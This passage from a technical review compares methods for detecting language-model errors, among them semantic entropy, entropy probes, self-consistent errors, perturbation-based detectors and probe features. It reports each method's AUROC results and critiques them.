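a nat being the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten different meanings would give the maximum, ln 10, or 2.30. Ten differently worded replies that all name George Eliot give 0, whereas an entropy over exact wordings would give 2.30. This fixes the dependence on wording that weakens MSP. But ten replies that all name Jane Austen also give 0.

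The score applies to the question as a whole, so the low-temperature answer would have received the same 0.90 if it had been "George Eliot". A score of 0 is also weaker evidence of consistency than it looks, because a model with a 10% chance of giving some other answer will fail to give it in any of the ten samples 35% of the time.

The grouping step can fail too. One model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes replied "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the method put the replies in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

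### The test in *Nature*

Farquhar and colleagues set out to detect one kind of error, which they call confabulation. A confabulated answer is wrong and also arbitrary, meaning that it changes with the random seed. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets might name the right protein variant on one run and a similar wrong one on the next. They tested six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions, covering trivia, Wikipedia facts, biomedicine, web searches and arithmetic word problems. Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without the grouping step, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a probe trained on correctness. P(True) shows the model its own sampled answers and measures the probability it gives to the main one being true.

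They argued from this that arbitrary errors must be a large share of all errors, since a probe could in principle detect any kind of error and still did worse than semantic entropy. That argument depends on the probe being a good one. Theirs read only the final hidden state, which has 4,096 or more entries, and learned from 400 examples. With so many more entries than examples, it could have fitted even random labels perfectly.

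Farquhar said in a University of Oxford announcement (2024) that semantic entropy would not catch a model's consistent mistakes, and that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic.

### Probes that predict the entropy

Semantic entropy takes a lot of computation because it requires ten extra answers per question. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict it from a single hidden state. To build the training set, they had the model answer each question ten times and computed the semantic entropy. They then labelled each question high or low, choosing the cut-off that made the scores within each class as similar as possible, and trained a logistic regression to predict the label from the hidden state. Training doesn't require knowing the right answers, so any set of questions will do, and the trained probe needs no sampling.

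The probes predicted high or low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, even when they read the hidden state just before the answer began. Some of this success was easy to achieve, because one biomedical dataset includes many yes-or-no questions. These leave little room for different meanings, so a probe could score well there just by recognising the question type. In a second, more convincing experiment, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B passages containing the answers to trivia questions. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although it had never been trained on questions with passages attached.

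They then used the same probes to detect wrong answers, and compared them with linear probes trained on correctness. On familiar data the two performed about equally well, with average differences in AUROC ranging from 2.0 points in favour of the correctness probes to 2.8 points in favour of the entropy probes, depending on the model and answer length. On new tasks the entropy probes did better in every comparison, by 7.7 to 10.5 points for short answers and 2.2 to 6.2 for full sentences. Semantic entropy computed from ten real samples still did better than both.

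It is unclear how hard the new-task test was, because the paper describes it in two incompatible ways. The main text says each probe was trained on one dataset and tested on the others, but a figure caption says it was trained on all the datasets but one. Stacey and colleagues grade these two designs differently.

Kossen and colleagues offer two explanations for the result. First, semantic entropy is a property of the model, so the hidden state may encode it more directly than correctness, which depends on facts outside the model and on noisy labels. Consistent with this, their probes predicted entropy more accurately than correctness probes predicted correctness. Second, a correctness probe may learn shortcuts that don't hold in other datasets, such as which subjects the model handles well in the training dataset.

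A probe trained to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness can miss errors that the model makes consistently. If a model repeats a wrong answer ten times, the question is labelled "low" in the training set, just like a question the model answers correctly. The better the probe learns to predict these labels, the more reliably it will miss such errors. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that semantic entropy itself reached an AUROC of only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built from common misconceptions, while probes trained on correctness reached 0.77 to 0.92. Wrong answers did have higher entropy on average, 0.115 against 0.060, but the two distributions overlapped too much for the difference to be useful. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) combines semantic entropy with the output of a correctness probe in a logistic regression.

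### Errors that repeat every time

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, isolated the errors that semantic entropy should miss. Take the model's most likely answer $r^{g}$ and draw $k$ further samples. The answer is a self-consistent error if it is wrong and

$$r_1 \equiv r_2 \equiv \cdots \equiv r_k \equiv r^{g},$$

where $\equiv$ means that two answers entail each other. Tan and colleagues used 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5. If even one sample differed in meaning, they classed the error as inconsistent.

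The experiment used two subsets for each model and dataset. The wrong answers were all self-consistent in one subset and all inconsistent in the other. Both subsets had the same number of wrong answers and the same number of right ones, so that trained detectors had equally many examples to learn from in each. The AUROCs below are for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions. The cross-model probe also reads the hidden states of a second language model.

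| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Cross-model probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Cross-model probe trained on SciQ | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The collapse of semantic entropy is dramatic but close to guaranteed. Tan and colleagues selected these errors because their samples all agreed, which gives them an entropy of zero, the lowest possible score. A right answer can therefore tie with an error but never score lower. Since a tie counts as half a win, the AUROC cannot exceed 0.5. The reported AUROC was nevertheless slightly higher in two of the eight combinations of model and dataset, probably because Tan and colleagues computed the entropy from ten samples, not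 the fifteen that defined the errors.

The probe's fall from 0.91 to 0.73 is more informative, because a probe doesn't use sampling, and the definition of a self-consistent error doesn't force it to fail. Hidden states evidently differ less between a repeated error and a correct answer than between a guess and a correct answer, but they still differ. Across all eight combinations, probes trained on the other dataset scored between 0.69 and 0.79 on self-consistent errors. These scores may be too optimistic, because each probe was trained on a subset whose errors were all self-consistent. In ordinary use, a probe would train on a mixture of errors and might learn mostly the signs of guessing.

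The sampling temperature also affects how often a model's answers agree. Suppose a model gives its wrong answer a probability of 0.9 and one alternative 0.1, and the two differ in a single token. At temperature 1, fifteen samples all agree 21% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which raises the wrong answer's probability to 0.988, so fifteen samples all agree 83% of the time. Some of these errors would therefore have looked inconsistent at temperature 1, which Farquhar and colleagues used.

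Token probabilities can retain information that sampling discards. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at answers to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.95. Agreement between ten samples was almost useless for finding errors among these answers, with AUROCs of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B. The entropy of the final layer's token distribution reached 0.686 and 0.732. A few samples will usually miss an alternative with a probability of 2%, but the entropy includes it. However, in tests by Tan and colleagues, the average token log-probability did no better than chance at detecting self-consistent errors on at least one dataset for two of the four models.

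### Ghost and flickering errors

A later experiment found the same split in a different type of model and dealt directly with the circularity. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan and colleagues (2026) tested two ordinary language models and two diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked answer and fill in its tokens over many steps. Each model answered every question three times. If all three answers were wrong, the researchers called the error a "ghost" when at least two of them agreed and "flickering" when none did. When asked for Dickens's unfinished last novel (*The Mystery of Edwin Drood*), LLaDA, one of the diffusion models, answered *Bleak House* all three times, which made its error a ghost. Dream, the other diffusion model, gave three different wrong answers, so its error was flickering.

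A detector that measures disagreement between the answers had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96 on flickering errors and 0.34 to 0.55 on ghosts. Darshan and colleagues warn against taking this gap at face value, because the disagreement score is almost the same number they used to sort the errors into the two groups. They ran three further checks.

In the first, they kept the groups fixed and measured how much the full responses varied in vocabulary or meaning, without extracting or grouping the answers. The gap shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.08–0.29 but remained in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. In the second, they used half of LLaDA's samples to classify the errors and the other half to score them. The gap remained on two datasets and nearly vanished on the third, PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works of varying fame.

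The third check used a detector that doesn't need sampling. While a diffusion model fills in an answer, software can record when each token becomes fixed and how much probability the model gave it beforehand. A classifier trained on 21 such features from single runs reached 0.60 to 0.79 on ghosts. Flickering errors were again easier to detect, although for Dream the difference was statistically clear on only one dataset. The diffusion models therefore show the same split that Tan and colleagues found, in which a detector based on agreement fails on repeated errors but one trained on the model's internal behaviour still finds some of them. The true difference in difficulty between ghosts and flickering errors is much smaller than the raw numbers suggest.

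### The mix of errors decides the winner

A detector's overall AUROC is an average of its AUROCs on the two kinds of error, weighted by how common each kind is. If a share $\pi$ of the errors are self-consistent,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \pi\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{self-consistent}} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{inconsistent}},$$

provided that both are measured against the same right answers. This makes it possible to ask when semantic entropy should beat a probe that comes from another dataset. The results of Tan and colleagues give a rough answer, rough because they trained a separate probe for each subset.

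On SciQ, the probe scored higher on both kinds of error for all four models, so it was better whatever the mix of errors. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy scored higher on inconsistent errors for three of the four models. For one of these, Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy scored 0.923 on inconsistent errors and the probe 0.899, but on self-consistent errors semantic entropy scored 0.522 and the probe 0.740. Semantic entropy would therefore be better overall for this model only if fewer than about 10% of the errors were self-consistent. For the other two of the three, the break-even points are 6% and 17%.

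Actual shares are probably higher. When Darshan and colleagues grouped answers by mutual entailment, ghosts made up 23% to 56% of the errors of the two ordinary models. Their definition is looser because it requires only two matching answers out of three. The share of errors that would stay consistent across fifteen samples must therefore be lower. The share also depends heavily on the grouping rule. For LLaDA on PopQA, it was 65% when they compared words and 20% when they used entailment.

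How well semantic entropy works also varies between benchmarks. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) checked whether models made the same error when the prompt changed. Most errors on TruthfulQA persisted, while a much larger share on Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, looked like random guessing. Semantic entropy will therefore seem to work well if it is tested only on obscure facts, but hardly at all if it is tested only on misconceptions. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) likewise found that no family of detectors did best on every benchmark.

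The original *Nature* result is harder to reconcile with these figures, since semantic entropy beat the probe by 10 points in that study. One likely reason is that its probe was weak. Tan and colleagues trained a small neural network on each layer and kept the best one, while Farquhar and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the last layer.

### Larger models

Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly with size.

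They leave the cause open, suggesting misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training. Misconceptions in the data would explain the pattern fairly well. A small model guesses when it has not stored a fact, and a larger model stores more facts, so those guesses disappear. But when a myth appears often in the training data, extra capacity only helps the model store it. Some guesses may also become fixed wrong answers. *The Alignment Paradox* attributes the errors to later training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions. In models trained this way, more than 68% of one class of confident errors persisted across ten resamplings.

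If the trend holds, semantic entropy will get worse at detecting errors as models improve. For example, if its AUROC is 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones, and a model makes 100 inconsistent errors and 50 self-consistent ones, the overall AUROC is 0.74. If a larger model makes 30 inconsistent errors and still makes 50 self-consistent ones, the overall AUROC falls to 0.62, although the detector is no worse at either kind. Tests by Farquhar and colleagues provide some evidence against this trend, since semantic entropy's AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so the question remains open for today's models.

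### Reading the answer with a second model

Only 9.6% of the questions that drew a self-consistent error from Qwen2.5-14B led Llama-3.1-70B to repeat the same error. This gave Tan and colleagues the idea for the cross-model probe. A second language model, the verifier, reads the question and the first model's answer. One probe scores the first model's hidden state, another scores the verifier's, and the detector combines them:

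$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\, s_{\text{model}} + \lambda\, s_{\text{verifier}}.$$

They chose the weight $\lambda$ on validation data. The verifier processes the text once and generates nothing, so the method takes far less compute than sampling answers from two models and comparing them, but it needs correctness labels for both probes.

On self-consistent errors, adding the verifier raised AUROC by 5 to 10 points for probes trained on the other dataset and by 1 to 8 points for probes trained on the same dataset. Much of the gain with large verifiers may come from using a stronger model that has stored the right answer. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B to SciQ questions, the model's own probe scored 0.825. A probe on Llama-3.1-70B alone scored 0.874, and combining the two added only half a point. With Qwen2.5-72B as verifier, the best $\lambda$ was 1, which gives the first model's probe no weight.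 If stored knowledge does explain the gain, the method is closer to fact-checking than to reading signs of error in the model that made it, and a developer who can run the larger model could let it answer the question. Results with small verifiers are better evidence for combining hidden states. A probe on Llama-3.2-3B alone scored 0.813, below the original probe, but the two combined scored 0.845.

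The method also depends on different models making different errors, because a verifier that has learned the same myth will not catch the mistake. The 9.6% may be unusually low. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that between 9% and 63% of one model's confident errors fell on questions where another model was also confidently wrong, though not necessarily with the same answer. The highest figure came from checking a model with few such errors against one with many. In a small exploratory test on difficult science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found GPT and Claude models choosing the same wrong option with high confidence.

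### When the model may decline to answer

Sadeghi and Becker also compared entropy with a probe when the model was free to say "I don't know". They asked Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B 4,000 PopQA questions, and collected the most likely answer and five sampled answers for each. If none of the six was correct, they called the error confident when at least four samples repeated the most likely answer, and uncertain when at most two did. Their untrained signal was the token entropy at the first token of the answer, which takes much less computation than semantic entropy. Their probe used the hidden state at the end of the question and was trained to predict whether any of the six answers would be correct.

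Entropy was better than the probe at telling uncertain errors from confident ones, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.87 against 0.59 to 0.71. The difference was statistically clear in two of the three models. Entropy's advantage is partly due to the circularity that Darshan and colleagues describe, since entropy measures the same spread that defines the two groups. The probe had also learned a different task.

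Sadeghi and Becker also took the questions whose main answer was not correct and tested how well the probe and entropy predicted which had a correct answer somewhere among the samples. With abstentions included, the probe led by 0.09 to 0.37 in AUROC, and entropy was close to or below chance in two models. A likely reason is that a model which reliably replies "I don't know" has low entropy at the first token, just like a model which reliably gives the right answer. The probe was trained on many such cases, since abstentions made up between 68% and 92% of its training examples without a correct answer. Among wrong answers alone, the probe led clearly in only two models, and no AUROC in that comparison exceeded 0.64.

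They then tried to make the models abstain more often by shifting the hidden state along a direction associated with unanswerable questions. Abstentions rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on uncertain errors, but by only 2 to 5 points on confident ones.

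## Testing whether an answer survives small changes

Repeating a question cannot expose an error that the model makes every time, but changing the question might. A well-founded answer should depend almost entirely on the relevant parts of the input. If a model says that George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch*, its answer should stay the same when "Who wrote" becomes "Who is the author of", but change when *Middlemarch* becomes *Emma*. Perturbation sensitivity signals are based on this idea.

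One of the three things researchers perturb is the wording of the question or claim, as in PCIB's stress signal. But rewording can also change correct answers. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) paraphrased questions from four benchmarks for 13 models. Overall accuracy usually changed little, but for some models and benchmarks more than 23% of answers switched between right and wrong. Where accuracy changed little, about as many answers must have switched from right to wrong as from wrong to right. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that 15% to 30% of multiple-choice questions got more than one answer across six wordings.

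Another option is to remove a span of text, which shows what the answer depends on. The third is to disturb the hidden states instead of the text. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (2025) adds random noise to the model's upper layers while it samples answers, then computes the entropy of those answers. *Shaking to Reveal* (2025) disturbs the hidden states through the text. It trains a generator to produce a disruptive prompt for each question and answer, then measures how far the prompt shifts the model's intermediate hidden states.

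In machine translation, Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) described in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* how small changes to a sentence can make a system produce text unrelated to the source. Adding a random token at the start of the sentence does this reliably, and *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) used the same method. Errors provoked this way may differ from those that occur naturally. For *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) had professional translators check 3,415 translations of unaltered sentences, of which 294 were hallucinations. The average log-probability of the tokens was the best detector that needed no reference translation. It beat a perturbation method that translates the sentence again with parts of the network randomly switched off.

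### How a wrong association wins

*When the Wrong Key Wins* offers a theory of why a model gets a question wrong when it has the facts to get it right. In its opening example, a model has to choose which of Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart recorded for Warner Bros. Records and was not associated with the All-Stars. Both men recorded for the label, but Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart. The model picks Clapton, perhaps because its training data tied the label more strongly to him than to Stewart.

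The paper calls such an association a latent key, and treats the answer as a mixture over keys $k$:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_k P(k \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, k).$$

If each key leads reliably to its own answer, the contest between the right answer $y_r$ and the wrong one $y_w$ becomes a contest between their keys:

$$\frac{P(y_r \mid x)}{P(y_w \mid x)} \propto \frac{\pi(k_r)}{\pi(k_w)} \cdot \frac{P_{\text{pre}}(x \mid k_r)}{P_{\text{pre}}(x \mid k_w)}.$$

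Here $\pi(k)$ is how common the key was in pretraining, and $P_{\text{pre}}(x \mid k)$ is how strongly pretraining associated the question's content with that key. The paper acknowledges that the link to pretraining is an assumption.

Two experiments support the account. In one, the researchers trained three small models further on sentences about fictional people, varying how often an institution appeared with each person. Mentioning the institution then shifted the models towards the person it had appeared with more often. This happened in all nine runs, although the effect was about ten times larger in Ministral than in Llama.

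The other experiment used 91 questions that a model had got wrong, each with one keyword favouring the wrong answer and another favouring the right one. When the model answered again ten times, it was right 37.9% of the time. Blanking out the misleading keyword raised this to 52.4%, and blanking out the helpful one lowered it to 15.4%. Blanking out a random span as long as the misleading keyword left it at 38.0%. The researchers used the correct answers to identify these keywords, so a detector without those answers needs another way to tell misleading keywords from helpful ones.

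### Removing the strongest clue, then looking again

Blanking out a keyword moved the model's preference by an average of 0.453 when its answer was wrong and 0.500 when it was right, so a detector that treated fragility as a sign of error would fail here. The two-stage detector instead checks which way the preference moves once the strongest clue is removed.

It starts with the chosen answer $y_c$ and an alternative $y_a$, and computes the margin between their average log-probabilities per token:

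$$m(x) = \ell(y_c \mid x) - \ell(y_a \mid x).$$

It then splits the input into two-word spans and, one span at a time, replaces the vectors that represent the span's words with an average vector. The effect of span $s$ is $u_s = m(x) - m(x \setminus s)$, which is positive if the span supported the chosen answer. The detector then deletes the span with the largest effect in either direction and repeats the whole procedure on the shortened text.

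In one of the paper's examples, a model wrongly preferred Peter Higgs to Stephen Hawking by a margin of 0.67. Deleting the phrase "received an honorary doctorate" changed the margin to −0.33, putting Hawking ahead. In another, the model correctly chose Shinya Yamanaka by a margin of 1.63, and deleting a mention of the Canada Gairdner award reduced it to 0.01. The margin fell more for the correct answer than for the wrong one (1.62 against 1.00), but the correct answer stayed ahead.

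A logistic regression learns to recognise such patterns from about a thousand labelled answers per benchmark. Of its 127 features, 47 describe the answers' scores and how they change, and 16 describe how perturbation moves the hidden states. The other 64, about half the total, are hidden-state readings like those a conventional probe uses, compressed by principal component analysis, and require no perturbation.

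### Results and the answers on offer

The AUROCs below are for Llama-3.1-8B. In ScientistQA, the model chooses between two scientists based on clues. DROP tests reading comprehension, and GSM8K consists of school arithmetic problems. SelfCheckGPT samples more responses and checks whether they contradict the original.

| Test | Two-stage detector | Mid-layer probe | SAPLMA | SelfCheckGPT | Semantic entropy |
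|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistQA, known facts | 0.910 | 0.730 | 0.671 | 0.593 | 0.518 |
| ScientistQA, all questions | 0.794 | 0.646 | 0.657 | 0.580 | 0.528 |
| TriviaQA | 0.949 | 0.873 | 0.840 | 0.747 | 0.708 |
| DROP | 0.919 | 0.826 | 0.869 | 0.765 | 0.752 |
| GSM8K | 0.747 | 0.806 | 0.719 | 0.790 | 0.503 |
| Transfer to new domains | 0.931 | 0.753 | 0.612 | – | – |

The 0.910 figure covers only questions for which a separate test gave strong evidence that the model had the relevant facts. In this subset, 57% of the errors recurred in at least five of six samples, which helps explain why semantic entropy performs close to chance. Perturbation can evidently catch some errors that recur across samples.

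The transfer test was less demanding than it looks, because the researchers changed the topic from scientists to athletes, musicians and buildings but kept the two-candidate format and again used only questions where the model knew the facts. Performance fell more when the task changed. A detector trained on TriviaQA scored 0.709 on DROP, compared with 0.919 for one trained on DROP.

The alternative answer also makes the task easier. On TriviaQA, the model chooses between the correct answer and a prepared wrong one, so the detector always sees the correct answer, though it isn't told which one that is. For DROP and GSM8K, a language model wrote the alternative and may have contributed knowledge that the tested model lacked. The researchers also tried a version that sees only the model's own answer, which is closer to what a developer could use on open questions. For Llama, this version's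 AUROC was 0.896 on TriviaQA and 0.873 on DROP. For Qwen on DROP, removing the alternative lowered AUROC from 0.907 to 0.728.

### What perturbation adds to the probe

To measure what the theory adds to an ordinary probe, the researchers trained one classifier on unperturbed hidden states and another on the same states plus the shifts caused by perturbation.

| Model | ScientistQA, without shifts | With shifts | New domains, without shifts | With shifts |
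|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.894 | 0.910 | 0.854 | 0.896 |
| Mistral | 0.807 | 0.825 | 0.695 | 0.832 |
| Qwen | 0.762 | 0.853 | 0.627 | 0.829 |

The average gain is 0.042 on familiar data (the paper's table lists 0.091, which does not match its own rows) and 0.127 on new domains. This is good evidence that the responses to perturbation transfer better than the hidden states.

But perturbation explains little of the detector's lead over other probes on familiar data. For Llama, the unperturbed features alone reach 0.894, while SAPLMA reaches 0.671. A likely reason is that these features include hidden states for both candidate answers, whereas SAPLMA uses only those for the chosen one.

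The choice of span matters too, as the theory predicts. Perturbing random spans instead of the most influential ones lowered AUROC on the new domains by 0.050 for Llama, 0.110 for Mistral and 0.096 for Qwen. The second round of removal contributed less, about 0.02 on ScientistQA.

### Arithmetic, missing facts and false beliefs

On GSM8K, the detector scored between 0.74 and 0.76 for all three models. A wrong total can come from a mistake at any of several steps, so there may be no misleading phrase to remove. Sampling works better on this dataset, and combining the two methods works better still. In a separate set of splits, SelfCheckGPT scored 0.783 alone and 0.821 with the perturbation detector.

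Errors caused by missing facts are hard to catch because removing a misleading clue cannot bring out an answer the model never stored. This would explain the drop from 0.910 to 0.794 on the full ScientistQA set. A myth the model has learned should be equally hard to catch, since removing a clue may weaken the answer without bringing out a better one, as happens with a correct answer. Perturbation should therefore catch a repeated error caused by a misleading clue, but not one caused by a learned falsehood.

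The paper tests this reasoning by sorting errors by cause, and the results only partly support it. Misleading context accounts for 11% of the errors on TriviaQA, where the detector does best, and 47% on GSM8K, where it does worst. The researchers warn that the percentages are not strictly comparable because they used a different test of knowledge for each benchmark. Even so, something other than the proposed mechanism probably produces much of the TriviaQA score. The hidden-state shifts alone reach only 0.755 on that benchmark.

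### Comparing an answer with its neighbours

Perturbation can also correct a signal that has a different baseline in each subject. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, studied untrained statistics such as the hidden score, which measures how spread out the hidden states of a text's $m$ tokens are. If $H$ is the matrix of those states,

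$$\mathrm{HS}(H) = \frac{1}{m}\log\det(HH^{\top}),$$

and wrong answers tend to score higher. For large errors, the hidden score's AUROC was 0.92 on multiplication, 0.69 on historical dates and 0.53 on counting words. With the three subjects mixed, it was 0.57, because scores varied more between subjects than between right and wrong answers.

Their remedy, perturbation normalization, compares each response with copies of itself in which only the answer differs. For a statistic $f$,

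$$f^{*}(H) = \frac{f(H) - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $f$ over the copies. In a talk on the work, Yeats and colleagues use the question "What is 4 x 3?" and compare the answer 12 with 13, 9 and 15. Suppose that 12 has a hidden score of 2.0 and the others have 2.3, 2.4 and 2.5. The normalized score is then (2.0 − 2.4)/0.082, or −4.9. If every score in another subject were five points higher, the result would be the same. A wrong answer should look much like its wrong neighbours and score near zero or above.

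For the smallest errors in the mixed set, normalization raised the AUROC of the hidden score from 0.56 to 0.96 and that of an attention-based statistic from 0.55 to 0.89. These are large gains for a method that trains no classifier, but the test was very favourable. The researchers wrote every response from a template, used one model, and reported the layer with the highest AUROC, which can't be identified without labels.

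The six copies changed the answer by 1, 2 or 5 in either direction, so when the error was small, one copy was often correct. If the errors were evenly spread over the permitted sizes, a copy was correct in about two thirds of cases. The detector could then succeed because the model recognised the right answer when shown it. For the largest errors, none of the copies was correct, but the normalized hidden score still separated right answers from wrong ones well. Small changes are easy to define for numbers, but for a name or an explanation someone would have to decide what counts as one.

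### Pushing the final hidden state

*Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* describes CCPS, which trains a classifier on a model's responses to a targeted push. For each answer token $t$, CCPS moves the final hidden state $h$ in the direction that lowers the token's probability fastest:

$$h_s = h + \epsilon_s\,\frac{\nabla_h\left[-\log P(t \mid h)\right]}{\left\lVert \nabla_h\left[-\log P(t \mid h)\right] \right\rVert}.$$

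The method applies a perturbation in five steps, up to a distance of 20, and recomputes the token probabilities after each step. This yields 75 features, including the distance at which another token becomes the most likely, along with quantities measured without perturbation, such as token entropy. For multiple-choice questions, the classifier has only 9,542 weights, but it was trained on 18,650 labelled answers.

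The push adds no information, since all 75 features can be computed from $h$. It only selects which information the classifier receives. Some of that information can be calculated without a push. If the output layer gives token $v$ the score $z_v = w_v^{\top}h$, the shortest distance from $h$ to the boundary where $v$ overtakes $t$ is $(z_t - z_v)/\lVert w_t - w_v \rVert$. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) measures closeness to such boundaries directly and finds that hallucinated answers lie nearer to them.

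On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, CCPS had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.83 for three of four models. LitCab, which learns a correction to the model's output scores, had 0.65 to 0.78. The two tied at 0.771 on Llama-3.1-8B. CCPS was also better calibrated, with an ECE of about 0.06 for every model, compared with 0.11 to 0.46 for LitCab. On open-ended questions, Calibration-Tuning had a higher AUROC than CCPS for two of the four models.

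These results do not show that perturbation beats an ordinary probe. The paper's SAPLMA probes scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on the multiple-choice questions, which is chance level. Their accuracy almost exactly matched the share of correct answers, so they apparently labelled nearly every answer as correct. Other studies got far better results from SAPLMA, which suggests a fault in the training here. The paper also omits MSP as a baseline and does not retrain the classifier without the perturbed features. Its feature-importance analysis ranks the original token entropy among the most influential features.

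### The cost in model calls

The two-stage detector processes about 74 perturbed inputs per question, taking 2.65 seconds on an A100. Using the model's attention to preselect promising spans reduces this to 39 inputs and 1.68 seconds. Preselection lowered AUROC by less than 0.01 on every benchmark for Llama, but from 0.848 to 0.761 for Qwen on new domains. Perturbation normalization needs six extra passes over the response, and usually another model to locate the answer within it. CCPS needs one gradient and five passes through the output layer for each token, without rerunning the rest of the network.

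Unlike semantic entropy, these methods don't have to generate further answers, but they do require extra passes, which a plain probe does not. For Llama on familiar data, using the 74 inputs raises AUROC by 0.016 over the same hidden-state features without perturbation.

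## Nineteen features compared under the same probe

Srey and colleagues compared 19 features, most of them from earlier papers, to find out which are most useful for detecting a language model's errors. They computed all the features from the same answers and trained the same kind of linear probe on each, using the same training data and labels.

Five models of 4 to 12 billion parameters answered questions from seven datasets: three of short factual questions, two of yes-or-no questions and two of multiple-choice questions. Each dataset supplied about 1,000 answers, 80% for training and the rest for testing. A language model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, judged the answers to the factual questions. For the other datasets, software compared each answer with the reference answer.

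### What the probe received

Eight features summarise hidden states. The most direct is the final layer's state at the last token of the answer, and another is the average over all tokens and layers. Some compress the states into a single number. Circular variance, for instance, measures how much the layers disagree in direction:

$$V = 1 - \left\lVert \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L} \frac{\bar h_l}{\lVert \bar h_l \rVert} \right\rVert,$$

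where $\bar h_l$ is the average hidden state at layer $l$. It is 0 if every layer points the same way, 0.29 for two layers at right angles, and 1 if the directions cancel out.

Five features use output probabilities. The top-$m$ feature takes the ten largest next-token probabilities at each step, sorts them by size and averages each rank over the answer. For "Jane Austen" in the *Middlemarch* example, the first three averages would be 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Unlike MSP, these averages show whether the remaining probability went to one alternative token or was spread over many.

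Two features use attention, the weights that set how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. Every layer has several attention heads, each with its own weights. The lookback ratio of a head is

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{question}}}{A_{\text{question}} + A_{\text{answer}}},$$

where the two terms are its average attention per question token and per answer token written so far. A head that gives 0.02 to each question token and 0.06 to each earlier answer token has a ratio of 0.25. Averaging over the answer leaves one number per head, or 1,024 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B.

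The last four features are combinations. One of them, internal variance, consists of only three numbers: circular variance, token entropy, and a measure of spread among the layers based on the determinant of their covariance matrix.

### Raw activations lead on familiar data

The table gives averages over all models and datasets, with training and test answers from the same dataset. The second column gives each feature's size for Llama-3.1-8B.

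| Feature | Numbers per answer | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, mean over tokens and layers | 4,096 | 0.828 | 0.227 |
| Lookback ratio | 1,024 | 0.824 | 0.208 |
| Attention to recent tokens, plus mean token probability | 2,049 | 0.820 | 0.215 |
| Hidden state, last token and layer | 4,096 | 0.819 | 0.216 |
| Attention to recent tokens | 2,048 | 0.812 | 0.216 |
| Hidden states, all layers | 135,168 | 0.809 | 0.268 |
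| Top-$m$ probabilities at every layer | 320 | 0.765 | 0.200 |
| Internal variance | 3 | 0.756 | 0.154 |
| Top-$m$ probabilities | 10 | 0.753 | 0.185 |
| Token entropy | 1 | 0.583 | 0.326 |
| Mean token probability | 1 | 0.572 | 0.282 |

Raw hidden states and attention took the first six places, within two points of one another. More elaborate processing did not improve on them, nor did giving the probe every layer's state at once. Adding a probability signal helped a little, raising the score for attention from 0.812 to 0.820 and the score for a feature based on Mahalanobis distance from 0.648 to 0.660. Internal variance had the best calibration, though its ECE of 0.154 is still poor.

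The low scores for entropy and mean token probability are misleading. Srey and colleagues label mean token probability "Max. Seq. Prob.", but MSP is the product of the token probabilities, not their average. More importantly, a probe trained on a single number can reverse its ranking, which turns an AUROC of $A$ into $1 - A$. The paper reports that for some single-number features, probes trained on different datasets ranked the same answers in nearly opposite orders. An average AUROC close to 0.5 can therefore come from a useful signal whose ranking the probe sometimes reversed. Untrained entropy avoids this problem because the theory fixes its direction in advance.

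On multiple-choice questions, prompting for one sentence of reasoning before the answer generally made errors harder to detect, and prompting for longer reasoning only partly reversed this effect. On a set of harder mathematics problems, however, reasoning made Gemma more accurate and easier to probe.

### A few hundred labels

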